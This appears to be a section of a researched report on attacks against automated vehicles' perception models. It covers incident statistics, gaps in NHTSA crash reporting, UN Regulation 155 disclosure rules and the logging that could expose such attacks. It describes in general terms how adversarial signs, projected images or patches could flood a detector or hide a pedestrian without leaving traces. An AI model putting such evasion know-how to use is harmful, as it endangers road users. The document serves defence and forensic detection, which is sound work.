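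### What the incident figures count

Reported incidents differ greatly from laboratory research. Upstream Security's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) analysed 494 publicly reported incidents from 2025 and found that 92% were remote. It identifies servers and application programming interfaces (APIs), which apps and services use to exchange data, as the primary weak points. Of the remote attacks, 86% (about 79% of all incidents) needed no proximity to the vehicle or system.

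Upstream sells security monitoring for connected vehicles, including API security. Its investors include BMW, Hyundai, the Volvo Group and a fund of Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi. It has a commercial interest in showing that attacks are growing, but that doesn't make its count wrong.

The incidents cover the whole industry, so the 92% figure for remote attacks doesn't apply specifically to moving cars. They include ransomware that stopped a European carmaker's factories for weeks, and 68% involved data or privacy breaches. Some incidents did affect vehicles. In mid-2025, attackers used a companion app to lock owners out of their cars, controlled the ignition and doors, and demanded a ransom. This was a denial-of-service attack, but it didn't involve an AI model.

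In the slides of Upstream Security's *Automotive & Smart Mobility Global Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026), telematics and cloud systems are listed as an attack vector in 67% of the incidents, APIs in 18%, and driver assistance in 2%, or about ten incidents. The slides don't describe those ten, but they attribute 29% of all incidents to "white hats", security researchers who look for weaknesses without malicious intent, so some of the ten may have been demonstrations.

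Criminals have reason to prefer servers because one break-in can reach thousands of cars or a company that can pay a ransom. A roadside pattern affects only the few passing cars that run a model it can fool. Laboratory research concentrates on cameras, LiDARs and models because their weaknesses are new and scientifically interesting.

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed malicious latency or evasion attack on a road vehicle. The nearest cases are the cone protests and the mass order of Waymos, which Upstream describes in its slides as the first "Robotaxi DDoS". Neither required manipulating a model's input.

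### Why an attack could go unrecorded

No one is looking for attacks, so the absence of confirmed cases is limited evidence that none have occurred. The main US record of incidents with automated vehicles comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires named companies to report certain crashes in which the vehicle's automation was active within the preceding 30 seconds.

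| Event | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away after a crash, nothing worse | No report | Within five days |
| Other crash with damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Lesser damage, vehicle hits something or crashes alone | No report | Monthly |
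| Lesser damage, another vehicle hits it | No report | No report |
| Near miss or needless stop without a crash | No report | No report |

If a false sign makes a robotaxi brake and the car behind dents its bumper, the company may not have to report the collision. If a pattern hides a pedestrian who jumps clear, there is no crash to report. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) kept the reporting criteria unchanged and declined to require reports of near misses, partly because they would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA also uses complaints and news reports, but these depend on a witness realising that something unusual happened.

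The cause of a serious crash may be hard to find. A projected image leaves no physical trace, and an attacker can take down a poster before investigators arrive. The car's software may not have recorded an error. Investigators could reasonably blame glare, an inattentive driver or an ordinary weakness of the detector.

The wording of reporting rules can also exclude these attacks. Draft UN guidance on automated driving originally described a reportable incident as a compromised safety-relevant control unit, which would exclude a roadside pattern because it does not compromise any unit. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to cover any identified cybersecurity threat to such a unit instead. The new wording could include the pattern if someone has identified it.

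### Disclosure and software updates

A researcher who finds a weakness normally tells the manufacturer first and gives it time to respond before publishing. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor for new vulnerabilities and deal with serious ones "within a reasonable timeframe", but sets no number of days. They must report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work. The regulation doesn't require them to tell the public. Published research can also omit important details, such as which car the sign attacks fooled in the commercial tests.

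The time needed for a fix depends on the weakness. Lowering an admission cap may require only a small change to one setting. Retraining a detector to resist an adversarial patch can change its behaviour on every road, so the manufacturer has to repeat much of its testing. Under UN Regulation 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can demand further tests. UN Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage software updates.

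A new version of the model may also stop attacks tuned to the old one, since many of them depend on the exact detector. But the manufacturer can't count on this without testing for it, and cars that miss the update stay vulnerable. Regulation 155 lists a denial-of-service attack on the update server as a threat because it could keep critical fixes from reaching cars.

### Logs that could reveal an attack

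Regulation 155 requires data that helps detect attacks and analyse them later, but doesn't specify what data. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* highlights a data recorder for automated driving in the new UN rules. Under an older UN regulation for Level 3 lane keeping, such a recorder stores events like activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. These records can show whether the system was driving, but not why it failed to detect a cyclist, for example.

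To recognise an attack on the processing chain, investigators need the running time of each stage, the number of boxes before and after NMS, the number of tracks, missed deadlines, disagreements between sensors, and the exact software and model versions. With all of this data, they can distinguish causes that look the same from outside the car.

| Possible cause | Boxes and tracks | Timing | Other sensors |
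|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that floods the detector | Far above normal | NMS and tracker slow | Confirm few of the objects |
| Crowded crossing | Above normal | NMS and tracker may slow | Confirm most of the objects |
| Hostile program on the same computer | Normal | Several stages slow | Agree with the camera |
| Pattern that hides an object | Normal | Normal | Measure an object the camera missed |

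These records are small. Twenty four-byte numbers, stored 30 times per second, take up less than 9 MB per hour. Uncompressed colour images of 640 by 640 pixels, stored at the same rate, take up about 133 GB per hour for one camera. A car could therefore log the numbers continuously but keep only the last 30 seconds of images, about 1.1 GB per camera, and save them permanently after a crash, hard braking, a missed deadline or a serious disagreement between sensors. Compressing the images would save space but could remove a faint perturbation.

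Investigators can run the same model version on the saved images, using the same type of computer, to check whether the delay or missed object recurs. They can then cover a suspicious poster in the images and run the model again. If the problem disappears, the poster probably caused it, but they would still have to find out whether anyone had designed it to do so.

Such recordings show passers-by and where people drive, and Regulation 155 requires monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers. The logs also need protection from an attacker who has broken into the car, since the regulation's threat list includes deleting or manipulating event logs.
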